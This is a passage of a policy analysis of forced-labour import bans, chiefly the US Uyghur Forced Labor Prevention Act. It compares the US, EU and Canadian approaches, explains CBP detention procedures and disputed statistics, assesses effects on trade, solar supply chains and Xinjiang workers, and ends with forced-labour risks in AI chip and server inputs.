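The main risk is that forced labour goes unproved and the goods stay on sale. If the authority in the invented region could prove coercion at only one in ten of the 600 coercive factories, the other 540 would go on selling. Authorities will also have to choose which cases to pursue, and the Regulation requires them to consider the scale and severity of the suspected forced labour, the volume of goods, and the suspect part's share of the final product. A capacitor worth a few cents in an expensive server would rank very low on that last measure, although it could still get higher priority if the suspected forced labour was state-imposed. Under the UFLPA, the same capacitor is enough to bar the server.

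### Canada: the importer must supply information

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-35* (2026) takes a middle course. The foreign minister introduced it on 12 June, and at first reading it proposed to ban the import of goods made wholly or partly with forced labour. A customs officer would decide whether particular goods fall under the ban, without presuming that they do, and could detain them for up to 90 days, or longer if regulations allow.

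The minister could also list goods where there are "reasonable grounds to suspect" forced labour, and would have to name either the producer or the country or region. If a customs officer asked, anyone importing listed goods would have to provide the information the regulations require. If the importer didn't, the law would treat the goods as prohibited.

Lawyers distinguish between a burden of production, which is a duty to put forward evidence, and a burden of persuasion, which determines who loses if the evidence is not convincing enough. The UFLPA places both on the importer once the presumption applies. The Canadian bill clearly places only the burden of production on the importer of listed goods. An importer who hands over everything required has met that duty, but the officer must still decide whether forced labour was involved.

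The Canadian bill does not say how sure the officer must be. If the evidence were evenly balanced, an American importer trying to rebut the presumption would lose, while under the EU Regulation an authority that could not establish a violation would have to close the case. The Canadian bill leaves the outcome to the officer, whose decision is subject to judicial review in the Federal Courts but cannot be appealed under the Customs Act.

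This approach makes sense where importers hold useful records but the government is not confident that most of the goods are tainted. An importer could not win by staying silent, and an honest one would not have to meet a high standard of proof that no forced labour was used. Much would depend on which records the regulations required. If importers had to name only their direct suppliers, they could comply without anyone learning who did the work. If they had to provide records all the way back to the raw material, the rule would operate much more like the American one.

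The bill risks errors in both directions. A factory that coerces its workers but keeps good paperwork could satisfy the duty to provide information, and the officer might have no other evidence against it. An importer whose supplier in China doesn't use coercion could lose the goods because the law prevented the supplier from answering, even if no officer had found that anyone was coerced.

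## What happens to a detained shipment

On 9 June 2026 CBP replaced its June 2022 guidance for importers, which covered only the UFLPA. The new 79-page *Forced Labor Enforcement Operational Guidance for Importers* also covers the North Korean rule, withhold release orders and findings, according to Linklaters' *U.S. CBP Issues Comprehensive Forced Labor Enforcement Operational Guidance* (2026). CBP highlighted new process maps, sample notices and lists of recommended documents for high-risk sectors in its announcement. The law has not changed, so an importer can still either dispute that the UFLPA applies or try to rebut the presumption.

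### A suspected link and an established one

Suppose the server from the earlier example, assembled in Mexico, reaches a port in Texas. One of its capacitors contains foil that may have been made from Xinjiang aluminium. CBP's systems flag the shipment as a possible violation, perhaps because the assembler buys from a capacitor maker with suppliers in Xinjiang, and CBP stops its release.

*New Compliance Tools* (McAllister, Akers and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's summary of the guidance, describes two procedures, which depend on how much CBP knows. If CBP only suspects a link to Xinjiang or a listed company, it can detain the server and notify the importer, who then has 30 days to respond through an online portal. If CBP has determined that the capacitor came from Xinjiang or a listed company, it excludes the server, meaning it refuses entry. The importer can then export the server, destroy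 it, or file a protest (a formal request that CBP reverse its decision) with evidence within 180 days. An importer who loses a protest can sue in the Court of International Trade.

The guidance sets different time limits for the other forced-labour rules:

| Rule | What CBP needs | What CBP does | Importer's time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| UFLPA, suspected link | Suspicion of a link to Xinjiang or a listed company | Detains or excludes | 30 days from a detention notice |
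| UFLPA, established link | A determination that the link exists | Excludes | 180 days to protest |
| North Korean rule | A determination that North Koreans did some of the work | Excludes | 180 days to protest |
| Withhold release order | Reasonable suspicion of forced labour | Detains | Three months |
| Finding | Probable cause | May seize | 30 days to petition |

The 180 days allowed for a protest help an importer less than they appear to, because CBP has already excluded the goods. The importer must get that decision overturned while the goods stay out of the American market, whereas an importer who answers a detention notice can still try to prevent the exclusion.

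The two UFLPA procedures are also less distinct than the table suggests, because CBP can exclude goods on suspicion alone. Santos, Rock and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Complexities of Forced Labor Laws*, report that in April 2025 CBP began excluding certain high-risk goods without detaining them first. Importers of those goods could argue their case only by filing a protest.

Camel Energy, a battery importer that is suing CBP, alleges that CBP detained or excluded 95 of its shipments in the weeks after 21 August 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *CBP Faces Legal Challenge Over Exclusion of Camel Energy's Battery Imports* (2025). The company says that CBP gave it neither the evidence nor the 30 days to respond, and that its protests were then denied by default because CBP did not decide them. These are one side's claims, and the U.S. Court of International Trade's list of opinions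 issued in 2026, up to 25 November, includes none in the case.

### Showing that the law does not apply

Most importers who fight a detention ask for an applicability review, in which they try to show that no part of the product came from Xinjiang or from a listed company. Working conditions are irrelevant to this review, so importers mainly need records of materials and payments.

For the server, that means starting from the bill of materials, which lists every part, and tracing the suspect capacitor back through the company that wound it, the mill that rolled the foil, the smelter and the mine. At each step CBP looks for purchase orders, invoices, production records and transport papers. International Trade Today's *CBP* (2024) covered a March 2024 conference where officials described how they read these files. Carrie Azurin, who worked on the agency's audits, said her colleagues may check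 bank statements to see whether the buyer paid the supplier named on the invoice. They also check whether the quantities make sense, so a file can fail even if it documents every transaction. If a capacitor maker's papers show that it bought 10 tonnes of foil from an acceptable mill, but its output that year needed 25 tonnes, the other 15 tonnes came from somewhere else.

Bob Bekalarski, who oversaw enforcement at one of CBP's industry centres, told the same audience that no single document secures a release. He wanted an index and an account that traces the goods from raw material to finished product. He had seen files with 80 to 90 per cent of the text blacked out, which left him with more questions than answers. CBP will translate foreign-language documents if it has to, but this slows the review, and Bekalarski said he wonders whether importers who submit untranslated documents know what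 is in them.

The 2026 guidance is much the same. McAllister and colleagues conclude from it that sworn statements, redacted records, untranslated papers and incomplete information about suppliers' suppliers are unlikely to satisfy CBP. Troutman Pepper Locke's *High-Voltage Enforcement* (2026), another law firm's note, adds to this list general supplier certificates, form letters and basic invoices in high-risk sectors. CBP prefers documents about the specific transaction, because a supplier can sign a general statement without checking anything. It can also use isotopic testing, a laboratory check on where a material came from.

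Thirty days is very little time to collect all this from companies the importer has no contract with. In 2024 Bekalarski said CBP set no limit on the number of extensions, and another official said some reviews took only a week or two. Heather Litman, a lawyer whose firm had submitted more than 60 of these files, said winning was likely to take months. The importer also pays for storage, even if CBP eventually releases the goods.

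The guidance therefore encourages importers to prepare before anything ships. Miller & Chevalier's *Updated CBP Guidance on Forced Labor Due Diligence* (2026) describes the guidance's model importer, which traces each product back to its raw materials and, if it finds a possible Xinjiang source, stages a mock detention to see how quickly it can assemble the documents. The firm notes that CBP treats this work as part of the "reasonable care" that customs law requires of every importer. An importer that fails to take reasonable care can be fined as well as lose the shipment.

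A successful review of one shipment does not exempt the next. A lawyer quoted in International Trade Today's *UFLPA Needs Published Rulings, Lawyer Argues; CBP Defends Risk Modeling* (2023) complained that whatever caused CBP to flag a company would keep causing detentions, even after the importer had cleared the same supply chain with a 600-page file. Litman warned that an importer might have to submit documents 30 times. Bekalarski said that reviewers ask for less once they are comfortable with a supply chain, but that this takes perhaps nine or ten shipments. Santos and colleagues describe an early scheme in which importers validate a supply chain with CBP before the goods arrive, though only certain ports accept it. For a company that buys servers every month, such a scheme could matter more than any deadline in the guidance.

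### Accepting the link and asking for an exception

If the foil did come from Xinjiang, or if a listed company made the capacitor, an applicability review cannot help. The importer must ask for an exception. Akin Gump, a law firm, lists three conditions, all of which the importer has to meet:

- it has fully complied with the official guidance on tracing and checking its supply chain;
- it has answered all of CBP's requests for information completely and substantively;
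- it has shown by clear and convincing evidence that the goods were not made with forced labour.

An importer could therefore prove that every worker was free and still have its request denied because it had not followed the guidance or had left a question unanswered. McAllister and colleagues warn that a gap at even one supplier can undermine the whole request.

By March 2024, after 21 months of enforcement, CBP had admitted no shipments this way. Eric Choy, who ran the CBP division responsible for forced labour, said that several importers had tried. Some could not agree with the agency on what the evidence showed, and others decided it was easier to drop the Xinjiang supplier. CBP does not appear to have published a newer count, and Troutman Pepper Locke says that the agency's public statistics do not separate exceptions from releases after an applicability review.

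The record is consistent with the argument that nobody can gather reliable evidence about consent in Xinjiang, but it does not prove that the standard is impossible to meet. Choy said at least one company could have met it. That company withdrew to avoid disclosure, because CBP must publicly report every exception to Congress. To sell one batch of goods, an importer in that position would have to reveal that it buys from Xinjiang.

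A request can also fail on procedural grounds. International Trade Today's *Importers Say CBP Often Silent on Why UFLPA Detentions Were Overturned* (2023) describes an importer whose goods had entered through Minneapolis two weeks before CBP asked for them back. The agency reviewed the importer's documents for about six weeks and then excluded the goods, giving the reason as "failed to request exception". The importer's customs broker said they had requested one, asked for a corrected notice and did not get it.

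According to Harris Sliwoski's *The UFLPA, the Question of Legislative Intent, and Its Impact on SMEs*, members of a congressional commission on China have complained that importers tend to argue that their goods fall outside the law instead of seeking exceptions. Importers have reason to prefer this route. Tracing aluminium is difficult, but it is easier than proving that a smelter's workers could have refused their jobs. A successful applicability review also does not lead to a report to Congress, unlike an exception.

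### Why the statistics disagree

CBP publishes its UFLPA results on an online dashboard. Law firms have reported very different totals from it, mainly because CBP changed what it counts in January 2026. Under the old method, all the flagged goods on a single customs entry counted as one shipment. Now each product counts separately, so a stopped entry of servers, cables and power supplies counts as three shipments instead of one. AEB's *The impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act (UFLPA)*, a software company's guide, explains that the value is the same under both methods, and that a "stopped" shipment is one that CBP's system has flagged for further review, so officers may never detain or examine it. Santos and colleagues add that the importer may never hear about it. CBP's *Revamped Forced Labor Website and 2026 Update* (2026) announced that the agency would archive the old figures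 and stop updating them.

The table below compares the main published totals. The US fiscal year runs from October to September. The earliest figures, from JD Supra's *Hot Topics in International Trade* (2023), cover only the law's first few months.

| Period and method | Stopped | Denied | Share denied | Value stopped | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, from June, old count | 1,530 | 196 | 13% | $470m | JD Supra |
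| Fiscal 2025, old count | 7,423 | 6,156 | 83% | $191m | Santos and colleagues |
| Fiscal 2025, new count | 22,398 | 10,225 | 46% | $191m | Santos and colleagues |
| Fiscal 2025 to April 2026 | 17,651 | 10,959 | 62% | $295m | McAllister and colleagues |
| June 2022 to early 2026, new count | 69,415 | 25,292 | 36% | $3.94bn | AEB |

Troutman Pepper Locke's figures for fiscal 2025, about 7,325 shipments stopped and 6.5 per cent released, clearly use the old method. Its total is only about a hundred below the 7,423 in the table, probably because the two firms checked the dashboard on different days. If 83 per cent were denied and 6.5 per cent released, CBP had yet to decide on about a tenth of the shipments.

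Counting flagged products instead of entries cuts the share denied in fiscal 2025 from 83 to 46 per cent, although the goods and the decisions are the same. The entries that CBP denied contained fewer than two flagged products each on average, while those it released or had not yet decided contained nearly ten. Counting products therefore gives far more weight to the entries that CBP did not deny. By value, CBP denied about half of the goods.

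The total of 17,651 is harder to explain, because it is smaller than the new count for fiscal 2025 despite covering seven more months. It cannot come from the old dashboard, which CBP had stopped updating by April 2026. The number denied looks consistent with the new method, at 10,959 against 10,225 for the shorter period, so the discrepancy must be in the shipments that CBP released or had not decided. CBP may have revised its data, or the firm may have filtered it differently.

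The totals since 2022 also appear to have been revised. AEB counted 25,292 denials when the value of stopped shipments was $3.94 billion, the figure Reuters reported in February 2026. In July the Department of Homeland Security reported "more than 24,300" denials, according to Shapiro's *UFLPA Entity List Expands by 43 Companies in Largest Update to Date*. A running total should not fall unless someone has reclassified earlier cases, for instance after successful protests.

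At least one published figure is wrong. Santos and colleagues give 11,816 stopped shipments for fiscal 2024 under the old method. But a government fact sheet, *In Just Two Years, Forced Labor Enforcement Task Force* (2024), put the total for the law's first two years at just over 9,000, and Thompson Hine's *UFLPA Annual Strategy Update* (2025) put the cumulative total at only about 16,700 by August 2025. That later total includes most of the shipments for fiscal 2025, so 11,816 is too high for the year before.

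### What CBP stops

Value is a better measure of change over time, because the new method did not affect it. CBP stopped goods worth $1.78 billion in 2024 and $187.7 million in 2025, according to Groom (2026), who analysed the new dashboard for Reuters. JD Supra's *UFLPA Enforcement*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, gives $1.58 billion for 2023, $1.40 billion for 2024 and $183 million for 2025. The figures probably differ because one set uses fiscal years and the other calendar years. Both show a fall of well over 80 per cent from 2024 to 2025, even though CBP stopped more shipments.

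Electronics account for $3.28 billion of the $3.94 billion in shipments stopped since 2022, by AEB's figures, followed by base metals at $97 million. The electronics are mostly solar panels. Groom found that 82 per cent of the total value fell under a single customs code, for semiconductor devices, which includes solar cells and panels. Most of these shipments came from Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand, so CBP was looking for Xinjiang polysilicon inside products from other countries. Only about 12 per cent of the value came directly from China.

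Santos and colleagues list the five customs codes with the highest value of stopped products in fiscal 2025. Semiconductor devices led with $118 million from 442 stopped products, followed by drones, cars, telecommunications equipment and batteries. Integrated circuits, including AI processors, have a separate code, as do servers, and neither code is on the list. Drones accounted for 5,909 stopped products worth only $8.9 million altogether. By number, clothing, footwear and textiles were the largest sector, with 7,618 stopped products. These figures are evidence that CBP can act on a silicon input several steps up a supply chain, but not that it has often done so for AI hardware.

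The mix has broadened since then. Of the $295 million that McAllister and colleagues report for October 2024 to April 2026, electronics make up $180 million, cars and aerospace $54 million, and machinery $23 million.

### Why a release does not mean free labour

CBP can release or deny a detained shipment without establishing whether forced labour was used to make it. The shipments it had released by March 2024 had typically got through because CBP found no link to Xinjiang or a listed company, so it did not have to decide whether the workers were free. A released solar panel could still contain forced labour from somewhere else. Mondaq's *The Impacts of Forced Labor Prevention on US Trade Policy* is therefore wrong to describe released shipments as "eventually deemed free of forced labor". It also suggests that the high release rate may mean CBP lacks the staff to apply the clear and convincing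 standard consistently, but that standard applies only to exceptions, and CBP had granted none by March 2024.

Denials are also a poor measure of forced labour. Choy said that in most cases the government cannot prove that detained goods contain inputs made with forced labour, and that the presumption means it does not have to. CBP can deny a shipment because a supplier would not hand over its records, or because nobody responded to the detention. ArentFox Schiff, the law firm where Santos works, notes that the statistics do not show how many importers responded.

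Many importers probably decide that responding to a detention is not worth the money. Litman advised importers to skip the review if the goods were not essential or would soon be unsaleable, and the figures are consistent with importers doing so. In 2022 the average stopped shipment was worth about $307,000, and CBP denied 13 per cent of stopped shipments. In fiscal 2025, counted the same way, the average was about $26,000 and CBP denied 83 per cent. Solar importers, whose shipments tend to be large, have recovered more than 79 per cent of the value that CBP stopped. Santos and colleagues suggest that low value may partly explain the high denial rate, but they also think that CBP may have become stricter. The immediate exclusions that began in April 2025 could also have raised the rate, so the averages alone cannot show whether low value explains the increase.

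The release rate can have little to do with forced labour, as two extreme hypothetical cases show. If CBP stops 100 shipments with no connection to Xinjiang, and 60 importers abandon their goods while the other 40 produce good records, the release rate is 40 per cent even though the true rate of forced labour is zero. If all 100 shipments instead contain metal from a coerced workforce, but 80 of the importers have convincing forged papers, the release rate is 80 per cent.

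The stopped shipments are also not a representative sample of imports, because CBP chooses shipments it suspects, and one suspect supply chain can account for dozens of stops. To estimate how much of what reaches American ports was made with forced labour, researchers would have to choose shipments at random, trace each one to its workplaces, and find out whether the workers there could have refused the work.

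## What the presumption has changed for trade and for workers

A law like the UFLPA could keep goods made with forced labour out of the United States, make companies find out where their materials come from, reduce coercion in Xinjiang, or win compensation for workers. It can achieve one of these without the others. For example, if a factory sends goods made with forced labour to Europe instead, the United States imports fewer of them but the workers are no better off. Researchers cannot separate these effects using CBP's detention figures, so they have turned to trade records, laboratory tests, surveys and company accounts.

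Two reviews bring much of this evidence together. In *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*, published after the law's first three years, the Washington think tank CSIS calls the impact "enormous". Gonzalez De Aguinaga (2025), in *Effectiveness of forced labour import bans (updated)*, reviewed the public evidence on all such bans for a British research centre and found it "limited, mixed and relatively low quality". Their conclusions are closer than these quotations suggest, because most of the successes CSIS describes are changes in what companies buy.

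### What still reaches American ports

Direct imports from Xinjiang fell steeply between the signing of the Act and the first quarter of 2023, according to a RAND study that CSIS cites, but imports from China that RAND classed as at risk of forced labour fell only slightly. The smaller fall matters more because traders can keep a Xinjiang address off customs papers by sending goods through another province. RAND also found that American companies still had considerable exposure to firms tied to Xinjiang two, three or four steps down their supply chains.

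Cotton is a good test because Xinjiang grows more than 90 per cent of China's crop. Sheng Lu of the University of Delaware found that in the first two years of enforcement, American imports of cotton clothing from China and other countries fell, while American exports of raw cotton to China, Vietnam and Bangladesh rose. Foreign mills were probably replacing Xinjiang fibre, since weaker demand for clothes could explain the fall in imports but not the rise in cotton exports. It is less clear how much of this is due to the UFLPA, because CBP had already stopped Xinjiang cotton in January 2021.

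The BBC bought tomato paste in Britain, the European Union and the United States and had a laboratory check where the tomatoes grew. Some paste sold as Italian in Britain and the EU contained Chinese tomatoes, which the BBC traced to Xinjiang. None of the Italian paste it tested in the United States did. This is better evidence than a customs record because it compares similar products in markets with and without a ban and does not rely on paperwork. But the test covered only one product, and American shops may have sold less paste with Chinese tomatoes even before the ban.

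Enforcement can also quickly change where a whole industry buys and makes its goods. In March 2023 CBP began detaining vinyl flooring that it suspected of containing Xinjiang PVC, a plastic, and imports of vinyl flooring fell by 48 per cent year on year. Executives said they had moved their sourcing out of Xinjiang and some production to the United States. Some of the lost trade may have involved no forced labour, since importers with good suppliers also have reason to fear a long detention.

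### The solar industry's two supply chains

Solar panels account for most of the value of the goods CBP has stopped, and the industry's response shows how a company can obey the law without giving up Xinjiang suppliers. The largest Chinese panel makers set up separate production lines for the American market. They say these lines use polysilicon from Wacker, Hemlock Semiconductor and OCI, three producers outside China. The panel makers' other lines can still use Xinjiang material in panels for the rest of the world.

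Suppose a company sells 10 gigawatts of solar panels a year, 2 of them in the United States, and gets half its polysilicon from Xinjiang. Before the law, it used polysilicon from any source for panels sold in any market. Now it makes the American panels entirely from non-Xinjiang polysilicon. It makes the other 8 gigawatts with 5 gigawatts' worth of polysilicon from Xinjiang and 3 from elsewhere, so it still buys as much from Xinjiang as before. It has to buy less only if American customers want more than the 5 gigawatts of panels it can make without Xinjiang polysilicon.

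The separation also has gaps. Bernreuter Research's *New report*, a market analyst's summary of a 2023 Sheffield Hallam University study, says most of the Chinese companies' factories in South-East Asia could assemble more panels than they could make wafers or cells for. A factory that can assemble 5 gigawatts of panels but make only 3 gigawatts of cells has to import the other 2 gigawatts of cells to run at full capacity. Those extra cells came from China, and Bernreuter Research doubts that they were all made from non-Chinese polysilicon. In July 2023 CBP detained panels from Longi, one of the biggest Chinese makers, that contained polysilicon from another Chinese company, Tongwei. A silicon producer in Xinjiang had named Tongwei as a customer.

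The early stages of the American supply chain have since become less exposed to forced labour. According to later Bernreuter research cited by CSIS, all three non-Chinese polysilicon producers were very likely buying no raw materials from China by June 2025. Xinjiang's share of global capacity to make solar-grade polysilicon also fell, from about 41 per cent in 2021 to 24.8 per cent.

Although Xinjiang's share of world polysilicon capacity fell, its own capacity grew if world capacity rose by more than about 65 per cent over those years, which the solar boom makes very likely. Meanwhile, Xinjiang's share of China's silicon metal, from which polysilicon is made, has risen to 53 per cent. Polysilicon plants in other provinces may therefore depend on Xinjiang furnaces, on which the law seems to have had much less effect.

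### Other ways round the ban

Sending goods through a third country makes their link to Xinjiang harder to find, though it does not make them legal. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, working with The New York Times and Der Spiegel, studied videos that transferred workers had posted online and matched the buildings in them to satellite images. The Pulitzer Center's *China's Economy Runs on Uyghur Forced Labor* (2025) reports that the journalists found Xinjiang minority workers in 75 factories across 11 other regions of China. They traced the factories' products to 86 markets, with some goods reaching the United States through countries such as Mexico and Vietnam.

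Small parcels were an easier route because, until 2025, the *de minimis* exemption let packages worth less than $800 enter the United States free of duty and with little information about their contents. The Trump administration ended the exemption for China and Hong Kong in May 2025 and for all other countries that August. The Court of International Trade has upheld the change, according to Law360's *Trade Court Fine With Trump Ending De Minimis Tariff Break*. CBP now gets better data on these parcels, but it must also process roughly a million more shipments a day, as The American Prospect reports.

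An importer whose goods CBP has detained can also send them to another country. In a 2023 survey by the accounting firm KPMG, 45 per cent of companies with a shipment stopped under the UFLPA said they had re-exported it. Gonzalez De Aguinaga warns that countries without a ban may become "dumping grounds".

Some Chinese companies have sold their Xinjiang factories or dissolved their subsidiaries on the Entity List. CSIS notes that these factories sometimes keep operating under another owner or name, and sometimes supply the previous owner.

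### Better tracing, less openness

The same KPMG survey is the best available measure of whether companies look harder at their suppliers. It found that 85 per cent were monitoring information about the UFLPA and 69 per cent were checking suppliers against the Entity List. But 68 per cent checked no further than their suppliers' suppliers. For the server in the earlier example, such a check might reach the capacitor maker but would miss the smelter. The companies were also describing their own diligence, which they probably overstated.

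Putting a supplier on the Entity List seems to have more effect than publishing research about it. Researchers reported in 2022 that a Chinese parts maker in a German car company's supply chain was taking part in labour transfers. After the parts maker was listed in December 2023, the German company told CBP that it had found the supplier's parts in cars bound for American ports. It asked to hold the cars there while it replaced the part, and CBP agreed. According to Congress, other carmakers using the same supplier appeared not to have come forward.

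Companies now trace their supply chains more, but they do not necessarily tell outsiders what they find. CSIS describes the solar industry as more traceable but not correspondingly more transparent. PVC increasingly passes through commodity traders and logistics firms that hide its origin. An importer with a complete file can satisfy CBP while researchers and the workers themselves still do not know where the goods went.

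### Coercion in Xinjiang

There is no good evidence that the law has reduced forced labour in Xinjiang. Gonzalez De Aguinaga found none, and suggests that this is partly because the programme serves ethnic and political goals as well as economic ones. According to Chinese government reports, there were more than three million labour transfers in 2023, significantly more than the year before. Some of those may have been voluntary, but there is no sign in the figures that the state was winding the programme down. Nearly 300 of the online accounts the journalists studied had posted from factories and dormitories since January 2023, when the law was already in force.

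CSIS argues that the pressure has had some effect, pointing out that China has cut the number of people in detention by hundreds of thousands, dismantled checkpoints and ratified two ILO conventions on forced labour. The timing makes this weak evidence that the UFLPA in particular had an effect. According to Zenz, the state was already moving from camps to labour transfers by the end of 2019, more than two years before enforcement began. CSIS accepts that nobody can easily separate the law's effects from those of other pressure, and that China may have responded by expanding transfers.

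The financial damage to companies is easier to see. One textile firm said it had lost its whole international market after being listed. Operating income at Xinjiang's state-owned PVC producer fell by 18 per cent in 2022, 28 per cent in 2023 and 19 per cent in 2024, a total drop of about half. China's property slump probably explains some of that, since builders use a lot of PVC. In March 2025 Ma Xingrui, then Xinjiang's Communist Party secretary, called American sanctions "one of the biggest challenges in the region's development".

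These losses would help workers only if they made coercion too expensive to continue, and the state can cushion such losses. A study published by the Centre for Economic Policy Research examined earlier American sanctions on the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state paramilitary conglomerate that helps run labour transfers. It compared the share prices of companies the Corps controls with those of unrelated firms. The sanctions cost the Corps's companies 1.15 percentage points of return, or about $129 million in market value. The Corps then received cheaper loans, lower taxes and larger subsidies.

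Private companies get less protection, and a few in China have said they now refuse transferred workers. That is the most promising sign that the law affects coercion as well as trade. It is still hard to know what happens to the workers these companies turn away. They might stay on their farms, or officials might assign them to a factory that sells only within China.

### Who gets compensation

When a private employer is responsible for the coercion, an import ban can lead it to compensate workers. In July 2020 CBP issued a withhold release order against gloves from factories owned by Top Glove, a Malaysian manufacturer whose migrant workers had gone into debt to pay recruitment fees. CBP readmitted the gloves in September 2021, by which time, it said, the company had paid workers more than $30 million. The ban worked because Top Glove wanted its American customers back and could do what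 CBP required, which was to repay the workers and improve their living conditions.

Gonzalez De Aguinaga found that workers have received compensation where CBP has made it a condition, though none of the bans in force legally requires it. The evidence comes from a few case studies, and it is unclear whether better policies last or whether workers notice them. Suppliers have also borne much more of the cost than the brands that buy from them. A systematic analysis of Section 307 cases found no evidence to support some people's allegation that the Malaysian bans hurt workers.

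Even if a factory in China paid transferred Uyghurs well, returned their documents and unlocked the dormitory, they might still be unable to leave, because the factory's owner cannot lift the state's threat of detention. Some transferred workers told journalists that they earned more than they would have in Xinjiang, according to the Pulitzer Center. One at first had to tell a minder whenever he left the factory.

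A factory can stop taking transferred workers, but that only ends its own part in the programme. The UFLPA does not require anyone to find the former workers or pay them anything. Uyghur organisations abroad still support import bans, arguing that continued trade legitimises the system and makes it profitable.

A government that imposes forced labour can also end it. Uzbekistan dismantled its system of forced cotton picking after years of boycotts and other economic pressure, without a US ban on its cotton. Gonzalez De Aguinaga found evidence that a Section 307 ban on Turkmen cotton contributed to a reduction in forced labour in Turkmenistan. Both governments coerced people mainly to harvest cotton. The Chinese government also wants to assimilate the people it moves, so lost export income is less likely to change its policy.

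### Did enforcement weaken?

The law's effect depends on importers expecting CBP to act, and in 2025 many stopped expecting it to. The American Prospect reports that CBP stopped an average of 365 shipments a month under the UFLPA from January 2023 to September 2024. The number rose to 1,945 in January 2025, as importers rushed to beat new tariffs, then fell below 200 in April, May and July. In early September CBP's website showed only 14 stops for July, but the figure changed to 184 after a reporter asked about it.

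CBP replied that it had become more active, with 565 detentions a month so far in fiscal 2025 against 383 the year before. Both sets of figures can be right. Fiscal 2025 began in October 2024, and December to February account for more than half of its total, so a yearly average doesn't show the fall after April. Imports from China and five countries that often handle its goods stayed level overall, so the suspect trade had not disappeared. Detentions also fell too suddenly to be explained by importers cleaning up their supply chains since 2022, though some may have done so.

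The most likely explanation is that CBP had put tariff enforcement first, as Shawn Bhimani, who studies forced labour at Northeastern University, told The American Prospect. The State Department cited new priority sectors as proof that the administration was still committed. But the department had cut about 80 per cent of the staff in its human rights bureau, and the government had cancelled grants to groups whose research supports enforcement. Laura Murphy, who had advised the US government on enforcing the UFLPA, said that companies had noticed and were moving compliance staff to tariff work.

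In June 2026 the administration changed course, at least formally. An executive order directed officials to prioritise forced labour, and CBP published its new guidance and issued three withhold release orders, one on copper from Serbia and two on clothing from Jordan. Morgan Lewis' *Recent Trade Actions by US Government Signal Renewed Focus on Forced Labor* (2026), a law firm's note, interprets these as signs of a revival in enforcement, and the additions to the Entity List that summer support that view. Before these changes, between October 2025 and April 2026, CBP stopped about $15 million of goods a month under the UFLPA, as implied by the totals in the previous section. That was slightly less than in fiscal 2025.

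### Tariffs and the spread of bans

A supply chain can stay split only while other large markets accept the goods that America refuses. The US government has used tariffs to press those markets to adopt their own bans. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) to respond to unreasonable foreign practices that burden American commerce. In March 2026 the USTR opened investigations into 60 economies, and on 2 June it ruled against all of them. It found that 54 had failed to impose and enforce a ban on imports made with forced labour, and that the other six had a ban but did not enforce it effectively.

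USTR proposed tariffs of 10 to 12.5 per cent and imposed them on 23 July, with some changes to rates and coverage. The lower rate applies to 17 economies, including Canada, India, Mexico and the United Kingdom, that had a full or partial ban or had promised one in a trade deal (USTR, 2026). The European Union, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and Taiwan have special terms, and most others, including China, face a rate of 12.5 per cent. Some products are exempt. The 60 economies involved supply 99.4 per cent of American imports, according to USTR's *Fact Sheet*.

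Critics say forced labour is a pretext for the new tariffs. The Supreme Court struck down President Trump's earlier global tariffs in February, and the new ones arrived as his temporary replacements were about to expire. Covington's *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration* (2026) notes that officials themselves presented the investigations as a way to replicate the tariffs the government had lost. Four small businesses and 25 states are suing. At a hearing on 30 September, they argued that USTR had skipped the findings the law requires for each country, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. trade court probes Trump's 'forced labour' tariffs* (2026). The government's lawyer answered that the government did not have to prove a burden on American commerce "with metaphysical certainty". At the time, the judges were expected to rule within weeks.

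USTR's broader reply is that forced labour is both a human rights abuse and unfair competition, since a company that pays its workers properly cannot match the prices of one that coerces them. That is a good argument for banning goods made with forced labour but a poor one for these tariffs, which are the same whether the workers were free or coerced. Adopting a ban also generally removes only a fifth of the tariff, which falls from $12.50 to $10 on a $100 shipment. China calls the UFLPA protectionist too, but that criticism is weaker because an importer can avoid the ban altogether by changing suppliers.

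The pressure has nonetheless produced laws. King & Spalding's *Heightened Risks to Companies from Spread of Forced Labor Import Bans* (2026), a law firm's September survey, counts bans in at least 49 jurisdictions and attributes their recent spread largely to American trade policy. Indonesia adopted one in April and India in July. Argentina, Bangladesh, Malaysia and Thailand have promised bans in trade deals with the United States.

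Most of these laws do not copy the American presumption. King & Spalding says they are closer to the Mexican and EU models, in which the government must prove forced labour before it can stop goods. Canada has had a ban since 2020 and Mexico since 2023, but Gonzalez De Aguinaga found no public evidence that either ban had kept out any goods made with forced labour. If the newer bans work no better, a solar company will have little reason to merge its two supply chains.

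### China's countermeasures

China has made it harder for companies to comply with the American rules. In August 2026, soon after the Entity List grew by 43 companies, China blacklisted six US companies (Lawler, 2026, *China responds to expanded UFLPA Entity List*). China's spring 2026 decrees on supply-chain inquiries and foreign measures affect many more firms, because they can stop a Chinese supplier from giving its American customer the records needed to get a shipment released.

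Companies had become cautious about discussing their sourcing well before the decrees. In 2021 China threatened firms that had announced they would stop buying from Xinjiang, and most companies operating in China then stopped publishing such statements, according to CSIS. Many companies listed on Chinese stock exchanges no longer name their customers and suppliers. Firms that have left Xinjiang now have good reason not to say so, which makes it hard for outsiders to distinguish them from firms that have stayed.

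## Where forced labour can enter an AI chip or server

Solar panels make up most of the goods, by value, that CBP has stopped under the UFLPA. AI chips start from the same raw material, but so far the silicon in AI processors mostly does not carry the same risk of forced labour. The more serious risks in a server are in its metals and cheap components, and in the recruitment of the workers who package chips and assemble electronics.

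### Quartz and silicon metal

Many countries mine quartz. The purest kind, which refiners use in making polysilicon, comes largely from one mine in North Carolina, according to *China Plans to Dominate a Key Semiconductor Material*, a 2025 report by ITIF, a Washington technology think tank. Xinjiang becomes important at the next step, when furnaces turn quartz into silicon metal, because the region makes more than half of China's silicon metal.

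Most chip makers seem to avoid that supply. In its *Comments to the Forced Labor Enforcement Task Force* (2022), the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip industry's trade body, listed the confirmed sources of silicon metal for the main producers of chip-grade polysilicon: the United States, Brazil, Malaysia, France, Germany, Norway, Australia and South Korea. The association was trying to persuade officials that its members' imports were low-risk, and "confirmed" sources may not be all the sources. But Bernreuter later found that Wacker and Hemlock very likely buy no raw materials from China, which supports the list. Those two companies make about three-quarters of the world's chip-grade polysilicon.

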